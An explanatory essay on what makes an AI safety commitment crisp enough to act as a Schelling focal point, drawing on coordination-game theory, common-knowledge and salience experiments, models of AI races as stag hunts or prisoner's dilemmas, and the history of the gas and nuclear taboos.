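# What makes an AI safety commitment crisp enough to serve as a coordination focal point

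## What a focal point is and why AI developers might need one

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) developed the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He used it to explain how couples find each other in a crowd and how armies come to respect a boundary that nobody negotiated. People who think about AI policy have since applied it to AI development. A few companies are building systems that many of their own staff fear they may soon be unable to control. Each company is reluctant to slow down alone, and no authority governs them all. A safety commitment, meaning a public statement by a developer or a state of what it will or will not do, could give them something to converge on. Much depends on the commitment's line, which is the boundary between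 permitted and forbidden conduct, or between conduct that triggers a duty and conduct that does not.

### Meeting without talking

In what game theorists call a coordination game, each player does best by matching the others, and there is more than one way to match. Traffic is the usual example. If everyone drives on the right, no single driver gains by switching to the left, and the reverse is true in a country that drives on the left. Both arrangements are therefore stable, and neither is better than the other.

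The difficulty is choosing among several stable outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) adapts a case of Schelling's in which Liz and Robert lose each other in a department store with four floors. They meet if they go to the same floor, so there are four stable outcomes. Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there. She will go there only if she expects him to, which requires her to think that he expects her to, and so on. However long Robert reasons this way, he can't settle on a floor.

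People arrive at one much more often than chance would predict. Schelling put a set of puzzles to what he admitted was an unscientific sample, about forty people for most questions. When he asked them to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner they could not talk to, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. Two respondents picked at random would have matched about three times in four, compared with one in two for blind guessing. The gap was wider with more options. Asked to tick one square in a grid of sixteen, 24 of 41 people ticked the upper left corner, so a random pair would have matched there about a third of the time, compared with one in sixteen for blind guessing. Schelling also asked where and when they would meet someone in New York City if nothing had been arranged. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He suspected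 that Grand Central was popular partly because he had found his respondents in New Haven, Connecticut.

The winning answers are prominent and unique, and uniqueness may matter more. Schelling gave some players a map with many crossroads and a single house. The eleven who headed for the house all met, while the four who headed for a crossroads went to four different ones. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads.

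These players cared only that they met, not where. Companies and states do care where, so the games in which players' interests diverge are more relevant. In one, A got $3 and B got $2 if both chose heads, and the reverse if both chose tails. Most players still chose heads, including 15 of 22 B's and 16 of 22 A's, although it gave B the smaller prize. In another, two commanders each had to draw the line that their troops would occupy, knowing that a clash would follow if the lines overlapped or left a gap. Most players on both sides drew the line along the river, and the 15 who avoided it drew 14 different lines. Schelling concluded that a player who dislikes the obvious answer usually takes it anyway, because he knows that the other player expects him to and there is no other answer they could both count on.

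### Why private agreement is not enough

Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. In the Encyclopedia's example, every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late, while each thinks she is the only one who knows. When one of them says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but they do learn that their classmates know too.

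The difference hardly matters in a classroom, but it matters a great deal in an old puzzle that *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) retells. Two divisions of an army are out of contact. They will win if they attack together, but the enemy will rout either one that attacks alone. Suppose both generals privately favour attacking at dawn. Their agreement is of no use because neither knows what the other thinks. If one sends a messenger, he cannot tell whether the man got through. If the other sends back a confirmation, she has the same doubt, and so does the sender of every further message.

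In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and two colleagues measured how much common knowledge affects what people do. They paired players online as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to work with the other for a larger profit that came only if both tried. The researchers varied what each player knew about the other's knowledge. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15 percent of players tried to cooperate when they knew only privately that it would be profitable. That rose to about 50 percent when they also knew something of what their partner knew, and to 85 percent when a loudspeaker broadcast the news to both. Changing the payouts did not raise the rate among players who had only private knowledge.

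Nobody can hold an endless chain of "she knows that he knows" in mind. De Freitas and colleagues found that people instead treat an event that happens in plain view as common knowledge. In their second study, 89.5 percent of participants accepted an absurdly long chain of mutual belief for two people who had witnessed something in full view of each other, compared with 17.5 percent for two people who had each seen it from hiding. These were volunteers judging short scenes, and companies, which have lawyers and analysts to second-guess for them, may reason differently. But better staff would not solve the generals' problem. Two laboratory heads who assure each other by telephone that they would like to slow down still face that problem, while a public commitment is closer to an announcement over the loudspeaker.

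### A few developers and nobody over them

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

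Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a plan for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing he means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. His main reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He thought this had begun to speed up the whole field that summer. He sorted his measures by how many parties each one needs. Anthropic could admit outside evaluators to its offices on its own, and it committed to doing so. Limits on the rate of progress would need the cooperation of the other companies in democratic countries, and probably their governments. A worldwide limit would also need China's cooperation.

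Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Berkowitz also wondered whether they and Amodei would agree on what "slow" means. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei had already pointed out that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, the Chinese projects pull ahead. Washington could in principle bind the American companies, although ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists pushback from President Trump among the obstacles. No government can bind both American and Chinese developers. By 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) had reported in *Top AI builders are telling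 us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

So the wish to slow down is already very public. The developers are roughly where Liz and Robert would be if each had heard the other say over the store's loudspeakers that they wanted to meet, but neither had named a floor. This comparison assumes that each developer would hold back if the others did. A focal point alone won't restrain a company that would rather race while its rivals wait.

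What could they name? Most candidates rest on one of a few measures, and the terms for them come up constantly.

- **Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A **compute threshold** is a rule that applies to a model once its training compute passes a stated number, whatever the model turns out to be able to do.
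- A **capability threshold** is a rule that applies once somebody judges a model able to do a stated dangerous thing, such as giving a novice serious help in making a biological weapon.
- A **frontier safety policy** is a developer's published document saying which capabilities trigger which safeguards. It might, for instance, bind the company to protect a model's files against theft once the model reaches a certain level of skill at hacking.
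- **Pretraining loss**, or log-perplexity, is how badly a model predicts held-out text before the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed in November that developers use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

### Three tests for a line

*Salience* is how far a line stands out from the alternatives to every party. Schelling remarked that people lost on a circular plain may well go to its centre to find each other, but only someone versed in mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Similarly, a line that is obvious to machine-learning researchers may mean nothing to a senator or a ministry in Beijing.

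*Discreteness* is the degree to which a line separates cases into two kinds with nothing in between. Schelling argued for its importance with an example from haggling. A negotiator who has been demanding 60 percent can fall back to 50 and hold there, but if he falls back to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding. A party that gives ground needs a stopping place that differs in kind from those around it, so that it can answer any demand for more with "If not here, where?" Schelling thought this held for every sort of restrained competition, including war.

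*Verifiability* is how reliably and how soon others can tell whether a party has crossed the line. Schelling's puzzles did not need it, because his players either matched or failed to, and had nothing to gain by cheating. A developer that holds back for a year because of a rival's promise does need it, since it cannot see what the rival is training. This is why Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step for verifiability.

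A line is *crisp* if it scores well on all three together. One example, from Schelling, is the limit on poison gas. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use gas against each other on the battlefield, largely because of a tacit understanding. "No gas" was the one limit that each side could be confident the other would think of. A shell either carries gas or does not, and the troops on the receiving end would soon know which. A rule that armies may use gas in moderation where circumstances require it would not be crisp. A dozen other rules would be just as plausible, every attack would raise the question of how much is moderate, and an enemy who had examined the crater still could not tell whether anyone had broken the rule. The promises of September 2026 to slow down are much closer to this second rule than to "no gas".

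A crisp line may still be a bad one. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found its interviewees divided over red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger a large response from developers or governments, and even the supporters saw difficulties. One interviewee said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. Self-improvement is also hard to forbid because the term could cover an ordinary improvement to a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions. A former researcher at a frontier laboratory summed up the case for and against red lines by calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

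*Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, an essay from about 2024, is an early attempt to apply Schelling's idea to AI policy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most tasks.) The essay counts "Shut it all down" as a Schelling point. This is the demand of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, that governments together halt work on smarter-than-human systems. Someone who hears a garbled version can still work out what everybody else is asking for. The author thinks the demand would no longer work as a Schelling point if it became "shut it down once models show signs of deception and power-seeking", because each party could interpret the condition to suit itself. A compute limit has a similar weakness, since anyone can ask why the number is not a little higher or lower. It becomes a focal point only when the figure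 is what the author calls a "Schelling number", one that people already treat as the standard limit.

Schelling's puzzles suggest that a deliberate proposal can help people coordinate, so there can be a point in drafting a line with care even if, as a reader of the essay objected, ideas usually spread first and people then coordinate around them without much reflection. In one puzzle, the finder and the loser of $16 had quarrelled over the reward. Each had to write down a claim without conferring, and the two claims could total no more than $16. A mediator suggested $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder, told each that he was telling the other the same, and left. All fifteen people who answered that question wrote down his figures, though he had no power over them and offered no argument beyond calling the split reasonable. The sample was tiny, and they were playing a game on paper.

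Extra detail can spoil a focal point. Schelling asked players with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a tax bill of $25 without conferring, and 12 of 16 chose shares proportional to income. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, most players split the bill in half instead.

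## Work out which coordination problem the parties face

A focal point can only help parties choose among outcomes that are already stable. Before choosing a line, a drafter therefore has to work out whether each party would hold back if it were sure that the others would.

Three small games cover most of the possibilities. In the tables below, A and B are developers or states, and each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, because only each party's ranking of the outcomes determines which game it is.

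### Three games

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. Here, holding back corresponds to hunting the stag, and racing corresponds to hunting the hare.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two stable outcomes are that both parties hold back or that both race. If B holds back, A gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing only if 4p is at least 2 + p, so p must be at least 2/3, and the same threshold applies to B.

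A line is useful here if it raises each party's estimate that the other will hold back above 2/3, and vague wording makes that harder. If A is 90 percent sure that B means to keep the line, but only 70 percent sure that B reads it the same way, A's estimate is 63 percent and it races. A drafter can also lower the threshold. If a guarantee raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, a probability of 1/2 would be enough. Promises help less than one might hope, because a party that plans to race still gets 3 rather than 2 if the other holds back, and so has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do.

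Swapping the 3 and the 4 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses these payoffs to represent the views of people who favour racing.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by racing whatever B does. Both would prefer holding back together, for 3 points each, to racing together, for 2 each. But trust doesn't solve the problem, because A gains a point by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back. Racing together is the only stable outcome, so the parties have no use for a focal point to choose between stable outcomes.

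Repetition can create a second stable outcome. If the parties play many rounds, each can hold back as long as the other does and race forever after the first breach. A party that breaches then gains one point once and loses one point in every later round. Whether this deters a breach depends on how much the parties care about later rounds and how likely they are to notice a breach. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives an exact condition. The line defines what counts as a breach. Without that definition, A may retaliate against something B thought was allowed, or let a real violation pass.

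In a bargaining game, every party wants some line, but each prefers a different one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends with different favourite coffee shops, each of whom would rather join the other at the less preferred shop than sit alone at their favourite. In AI, party A might prefer a compute threshold because it can do a lot with few chips, while party B might prefer a capability threshold because it has plenty of chips.

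| | B adopts the compute threshold | B adopts the capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the compute threshold** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts the capability threshold** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

These are the payoffs of Schelling's heads-or-tails game with unequal prizes. A should give way if it thinks B will insist on the capability threshold with probability above 3/5, and until one party gives way, they may have no line at all. A proposal that stands out can break the deadlock. It needs little policing afterwards, because neither party gains by leaving a line that the other has adopted. Announcements are also more credible than in the other two games, because if A says it will adopt the compute threshold, it wants B to believe this, and if B does, A wants to follow through.

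A company would have reason to endorse pacing in any of the three games, so the public endorsements in September 2026 do not show which game the developers are in, and they may be in several at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as coordination or bargaining.

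Sometimes the parties have nothing to coordinate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round pays each player 2 if both are unsafe and only 1 if both are safe, so they would do better racing if there were no risk of disaster. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 percent, and players who think it is lower have no reason to want a safety commitment. In this experiment, as in the earlier race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the player who takes it, whereas a real loss of control could also harm a party that had held back.

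### Is AI development a prisoner's dilemma?

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the claim that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. It identifies this claim with the popular case for racing, which is that if we don't build powerful AI, somebody worse will.

An early formal model supports the claim. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team settles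 on s = µ/(en), or on full safety if that exceeds 1.

Suppose µ is 1 and enmity is total, meaning each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Two teams will each choose a safety level of one half, making the chance of disaster 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose full safety. Two fully hostile teams effectively face a prisoner's dilemma. Each could expect twice the payoff if both chose full safety, but either would then gain by cutting its precautions a little.

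The result assumes that each team chooses only once, so nobody can respond to a rival's recklessness, and that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Later models relax one or the other of these assumptions.

Roussel and colleagues keep the single choice but allow the harm from a loss of control to exceed the value of victory. They measure this harm, C, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, and assume that a state which wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. For two evenly matched states, a winner-take-all prize and fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make racing the only stable outcome when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, and a different figure would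 move these boundaries.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, also models two countries that each choose once. It finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs of the technology exceed the advantage of getting it first. Dasdan points out that, despite the report's title, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for only part of its range and a stag hunt elsewhere. In another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

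*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the other assumption. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, and a firm can develop at a speed of at most 1. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The key quantity is the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which racing brings disaster.

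- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, and both firms do better by pacing.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and perpetual racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one example between the cutoffs, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. That difference of less than 2 percent is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to. A focal point could help in situations like this.

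Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing by changing the prisoner's dilemma table in three steps. They first cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race raises the risk of war, misuse and loss of control and leaves less time for safety research. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a worse one. Next they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring lasting domination. Rivals can steal a model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage the project. Finally they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which turns the game into a stag hunt.

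The conclusion depends almost entirely on the last step. Before it, holding back and racing have the same payoff if the rival is certain to hold back, and racing has the higher payoff if there is any doubt. After it, holding back is at least as good as racing if the rival is at least 1/3 likely to hold back, though the paper warns against relying on anything but the order of its numbers. The paper justifies the increase in the last step partly by what cooperation could achieve with verification and enforcement, which developers do not yet have. The table may therefore describe the game the parties would face with those institutions more accurately than the one they face now.

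Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, then racing itself threatens survival, because it could lead to war or loss of control. States that accept these premises, which are the usual ones for racing, should therefore see a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. The argument works for someone who accepts both premises and also thinks loss of control is likely, but it does little to persuade a government that expects to keep control of whatever it builds.

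Dasdan argues the opposite, that accelerating is plausibly the better choice whatever rivals do, though he does not claim to have proved it. Accelerating would gain a decisive advantage over rivals who hold back and avoid falling behind those who race. He also has to explain why a likely winner would prefer a general slowdown, and one reason he gives is that rivals can copy, steal or rediscover what the leader has. But if leads are that fragile, racing alone gains less, and the game becomes more like a stag hunt.

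Much of the disagreement over which game the parties face is about how likely and how bad a loss of control would be, and the parties themselves disagree about this. A developer that takes the danger seriously may have stag hunt payoffs while its rival has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The rival then races whatever the first developer does, so the first developer's best reply is to race too. A drafter should therefore identify the game from the position of the least worried party whose restraint the others need.

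### Facts that a drafter can check

Nobody can observe payoffs directly, but a few visible facts, such as the number of developers, give some indication of them. The 2/3 calculation was for a single rival. If A needs four rivals to hold back and judges each independently, it must be about 90 percent sure that each one will.

Armstrong and colleagues found that when capabilities are public, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, however, a lead also makes the laggard less willing to pause. Suppose the leader would win 73 percent of the time when both states make the same choice. The leader will match a pause once C passes about 0.4, but the laggard will not do so until C reaches about 2.8, compared with 1.6 for equally matched states. At a C of 2, the leader is in a stag hunt and the laggard always prefers to race. A line that places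 the same requirements on both may therefore need to include something extra for the laggard.

A drafter should also ask how soon a defector benefits. If the gains from cheating come slowly, the others have time to respond, and the threat of a renewed race can deter it. If a few secret months of automated research would give one company an unbeatable lead, the others may never get a chance to punish it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that speeds up unseen builds a lead before its rival can react, which makes pacing harder to sustain the longer firms keep new models internal. Armstrong and colleagues' model seems to support the opposite conclusion, since openness about capabilities raises the risk of disaster for two hostile teams from 50 to 67 percent, but those teams cannot respond to what they learn. AI developers can, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide for them.

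The last fact is whether outsiders can catch up. If they can easily copy a leader, a defector gains less, which favours restraint. But the parties that hold back also lose ground to developers who never agreed to the line. If that lowers the stag hunt's payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to below 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A drafter then has to bring the outsiders in or limit the pause to the length of the lead.

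### How a wrong diagnosis shows

The parties' conduct after a line becomes public is better evidence of which problem they face than anything they said beforehand. If everyone can state the line correctly and nobody keeps it, the drafter has probably mistaken a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt. The parties then need better detection, a penalty for cheating or a smaller gain from it, and clearer wording will not help.

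A stag hunt in which trust has broken down can look like a prisoner's dilemma without effective punishment, but the breaches come at different times. In the stag hunt, a party breaches its commitment after bad news about the others, and reassurance can bring it back into compliance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a party breaches even when it has good evidence that everyone else is complying.

The parties may also make the reverse mistake and waste years negotiating penalties for a line that each would have kept once it believed the others would. The sign of a bargaining game is that every developer endorses limits, publishes its own version and keeps to it. Enforcement doesn't help in that case, because the developers already keep their commitments but haven't agreed on a common line.

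## Choose a line that stands out to everyone

If the parties would rather match than diverge, a drafter still has to give them something to match on. Whether a line stands out depends on what people already know, and the drafter has to judge that for engineers, ministers and generals in several countries. Economists have studied salience in the laboratory since the early 1990s, mostly with students and small sums of money. Their results agree with Schelling's puzzles when both players gain equally from matching, but the pull of the obvious answer weakens quickly when one player gains more from it than the other.

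### Picking and matching

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, gave two groups of students the same open-ended tasks, such as writing down any flower or any year. One group could answer however they liked, while students in the other scored only if they gave the same answer as an unseen partner. About two thirds of the students trying to match a partner named the rose, compared with about a third of those answering freely. About six in ten of those trying to match wrote 1990, compared with fewer than one in ten of the others. For some tasks, the most common answer also differed between the groups. For example, when asked for a number, students answering freely most often wrote 7, while those trying to match most often wrote 1.

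Mehta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of salience. An option has primary salience for a player if it comes to her mind first, and secondary salience if she expects it to come to the other player's mind first. It has Schelling salience if it follows from a rule that would produce a match whenever both players used it. For example, few people would call 1 their favourite number, but two players who both follow the rule "take the first one" will match on it.

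A drafter who asks each party which line it favours therefore collects the pickers' answers. It would be more useful to ask each party which line it expects the others to name.

The line that stands out may differ between countries. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes an experiment in which Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing had Indian and American players try to match on purple, orange or green. Purple and orange each paid one player more than the other, while green paid both the same middling amount. When the experimenters drew attention to one of the unequal colours, Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow. Americans responded more strongly when the experimenters drew attention to green. The same hint can evidently influence two audiences differently, so a line that looks obvious in Washington needs testing on people in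 Beijing.

### When the obvious answer pays one side more

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) describes an experiment in which people in Chicago were asked to imagine that they and a partner could each go to the famous Sears Tower or the little-known AT&T Building across the street. If both chose the same building, each would get $100, and otherwise nothing. Ninety percent chose the Sears Tower, so two people picked at random would have met 82 percent of the time. In another version, one player would get an extra dollar for meeting at the Sears Tower, and the other would get an extra dollar for meeting at the AT&T Building. The chance of meeting fell to 52 percent, about the same as if both had chosen by tossing a coin.

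That game involved no money, so the researchers ran another for cash, with options called X and Y. When both options paid each player $5, 76 percent chose X, and a random pair would have matched 64 percent of the time. Next, X paid player 1 $5 and player 2 $5.10, and Y did the reverse. A random pair would then have matched only 38 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent expected from tossing coins. When the gap between the two players' payoffs was $1, the match rate was 46 percent, and when it was $5, the rate was 47 percent.

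*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) breaks the results down by role and shows that players failed to coordinate in two different ways. When the payoffs differed by ten cents, 78 percent of player 1s chose X and 72 percent of player 2s chose Y, so most people in each role chose the option that paid the other player more. When the payoffs differed by a dollar, most people in each role chose the option that paid themselves more. These results are hard to reconcile with Schelling's heads-or-tails game with unequal prizes, in which most players in both roles chose heads, though his sample was small.

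Obvious cues worked better in a game that looked more like bargaining. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, showed two players a grid with a home base for each and two discs worth money. Each player privately claimed the discs she wanted. If their claims didn't overlap, both kept what they had claimed. Otherwise, both got nothing. In some games one disc lay near each base, which suggested that each player should take the nearer one. In others each disc was equally far from both bases. The table shows the share of the available money a random pair could expect to earn.

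| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | Both discs equally far |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The cue still helped a good deal when the values were 6 and 5, but it made almost no difference when they were 10 and 1. The better results may be partly because each player can tell from nearness which disc is hers, whereas the letter X only points both players to the same choice. If so, a rule that puts each government in charge of the data centres in its own territory may stand out more than one that divides the work in a cleverer way.

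Unequal payoffs hurt coordination most when the player who gets less can see another option that would pay her more. Isoni and colleagues describe a "pizza night" game in which one player does better than the other whichever option they match on, so neither has a reason to hold out. Players agreed more often there than in games where each wanted a different option, even when the payoffs were as unequal as 17 and 4. A line that burdens one developer more than its rivals may therefore still work as a focal point if every other plausible line would too. The greater concern is a developer that can name an alternative under which it would come out ahead.

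Companies and governments don't know each other's payoffs exactly, but this uncertainty may not make it easier for them to coordinate. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) tested this by showing players only their own payoffs. The players couldn't ignore what they knew, and they coordinated no better than when they could see everyone's payoffs. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made people more likely to match on the prominent option when payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal. Organisations may do better than individuals. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng, whose work Isoni and colleagues also cover, found that pairs of people deciding together chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were close.

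### Level-k and team reasoning

Economists have two main explanations of how people find a focal point, and they lead to different advice for rivals with unequal stakes.

In *level-k reasoning*, a player starts by guessing how someone would choose on impulse (a level-0 player), then works out the best reply. A level-1 player replies to an imagined level-0 partner, a level-2 player replies to an imagined level-1 partner, and most people stop after a few steps. Crawford and colleagues assumed that level-0 players tend to choose the option with the higher payoff for themselves, and that a label such as X matters to them only when payoffs are equal.

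Suppose a level-0 player has a 0.52 probability of choosing the option that pays her more. In the ten-cent game, a level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to choose X with that probability. X is therefore worth 0.52 × $5, or $2.60, to him, and Y is worth 0.48 × $5.10, or about $2.45, so he chooses X, which pays his partner more. If the higher payoff rises to $6, Y is worth 0.48 × $6, or $2.88, and he switches to it. Player 2 makes the same calculation with the letters reversed, so two level-1 players always fail to coordinate. When the difference is ten cents, each chooses the option that pays the other more, and when it is a dollar, each chooses the option that pays himself more. Two level-2 players also fail to coordinate. Any probability between about 0.505 and 0.545 produces this switch between the two games, which is the pattern in the experiment.

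In *team reasoning*, a player asks which rule would be best for both players if both followed it, and then follows that rule. "Take what pays you more" and "let the other player have more" both guarantee a mismatch, but "choose X" works. Team reasoners would therefore both choose X in the ten-cent game, even though one of them would get ten cents less. Most players in that experiment did not do this.

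Other experiments favour team reasoning. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran two experiments to separate the theories. One strongly supported team reasoning, while the other supported a close relative of level-k. In one game from Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, two players tried to match on one of three options, which paid them 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 9. Sixty-nine percent chose the last option, although the level-k model predicts that nobody who thinks even one step ahead would do so. It was the only option without a mirror image, and it paid both players equally. When it paid 9 and 8 instead, only 5.6 percent chose it, since both players could then do better with 10 and 9. Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental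 bargaining games*, found further support for the theory, though some players favoured by the cue did not take their advantage.

People seem to use both kinds of reasoning. Isoni and colleagues cite work by Jonas van Elten and Stefan Penczynski, who studied players' reasoning directly and found team reasoning more common when interests coincided and level-k more common when they clashed. For AI rivals, level-k is the safer assumption. If one company prefers a compute threshold and another a capability threshold, each will start by asking what the other wants, and publicizing one of the lines may do little to settle which they adopt. A drafter would do better to look first for a line that burdens the parties about equally, and to use prominence only to choose among such lines. The 69 percent who chose 9 and 9 passed up an extra point for one of the players to get an option that was both unique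 and equal. A slightly less efficient line may be worth choosing for the same reason.

### Why "none" holds where "some" would not

Armies face much higher stakes than students do, and some have kept to lines without negotiating where to draw them. Schelling's example is "no gas" in the Second World War. The armies in Europe could have limited gas to use against soldiers, in defence or after a warning, but none of them could have counted on the enemy to pick the same rule. "No gas" also had a precedent in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbade the use of gas in war, although the United States had not ratified it.

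Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, both against armies that could not retaliate with gas. The line against using it was as obvious there as in Europe, but the attackers had much less to lose by crossing it.

Schelling thought that nuclear weapons raised the same issue in a purer form, because physics alone did not explain why people set them apart. In the early 1960s the United States fielded a nuclear warhead with the force of about 10 to 20 tons of TNT. The most powerful conventional bomb it has dropped in combat, in Afghanistan in 2017, had a force of about 11 tons. Anyone who judged weapons by explosive force could have called the small warhead ordinary artillery. Schelling argued that nuclear weapons were different mainly because of a shared tradition that they were different. Both sides would recognise the first nuclear explosion, however small,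 as crossing a line, whereas no particular yield would have stood out to them as a limit.

American leaders did not always welcome that tradition. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in private that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. By 1964, President Johnson was telling voters that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon".

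In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald asked why the United States had not used nuclear weapons since 1945. She argued that fear of retaliation could not fully explain this, because the country also held back against opponents that had no nuclear weapons, including Iraq in 1991. She concluded that protest movements and non-nuclear states had helped build a moral prohibition, and that leaders came to regard using nuclear weapons as something a civilised country does not do.

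Her critics doubt that the prohibition is that strong. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul called it a tradition rather than a taboo and explained it largely by leaders' concern for their reputation and fear of setting a precedent. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

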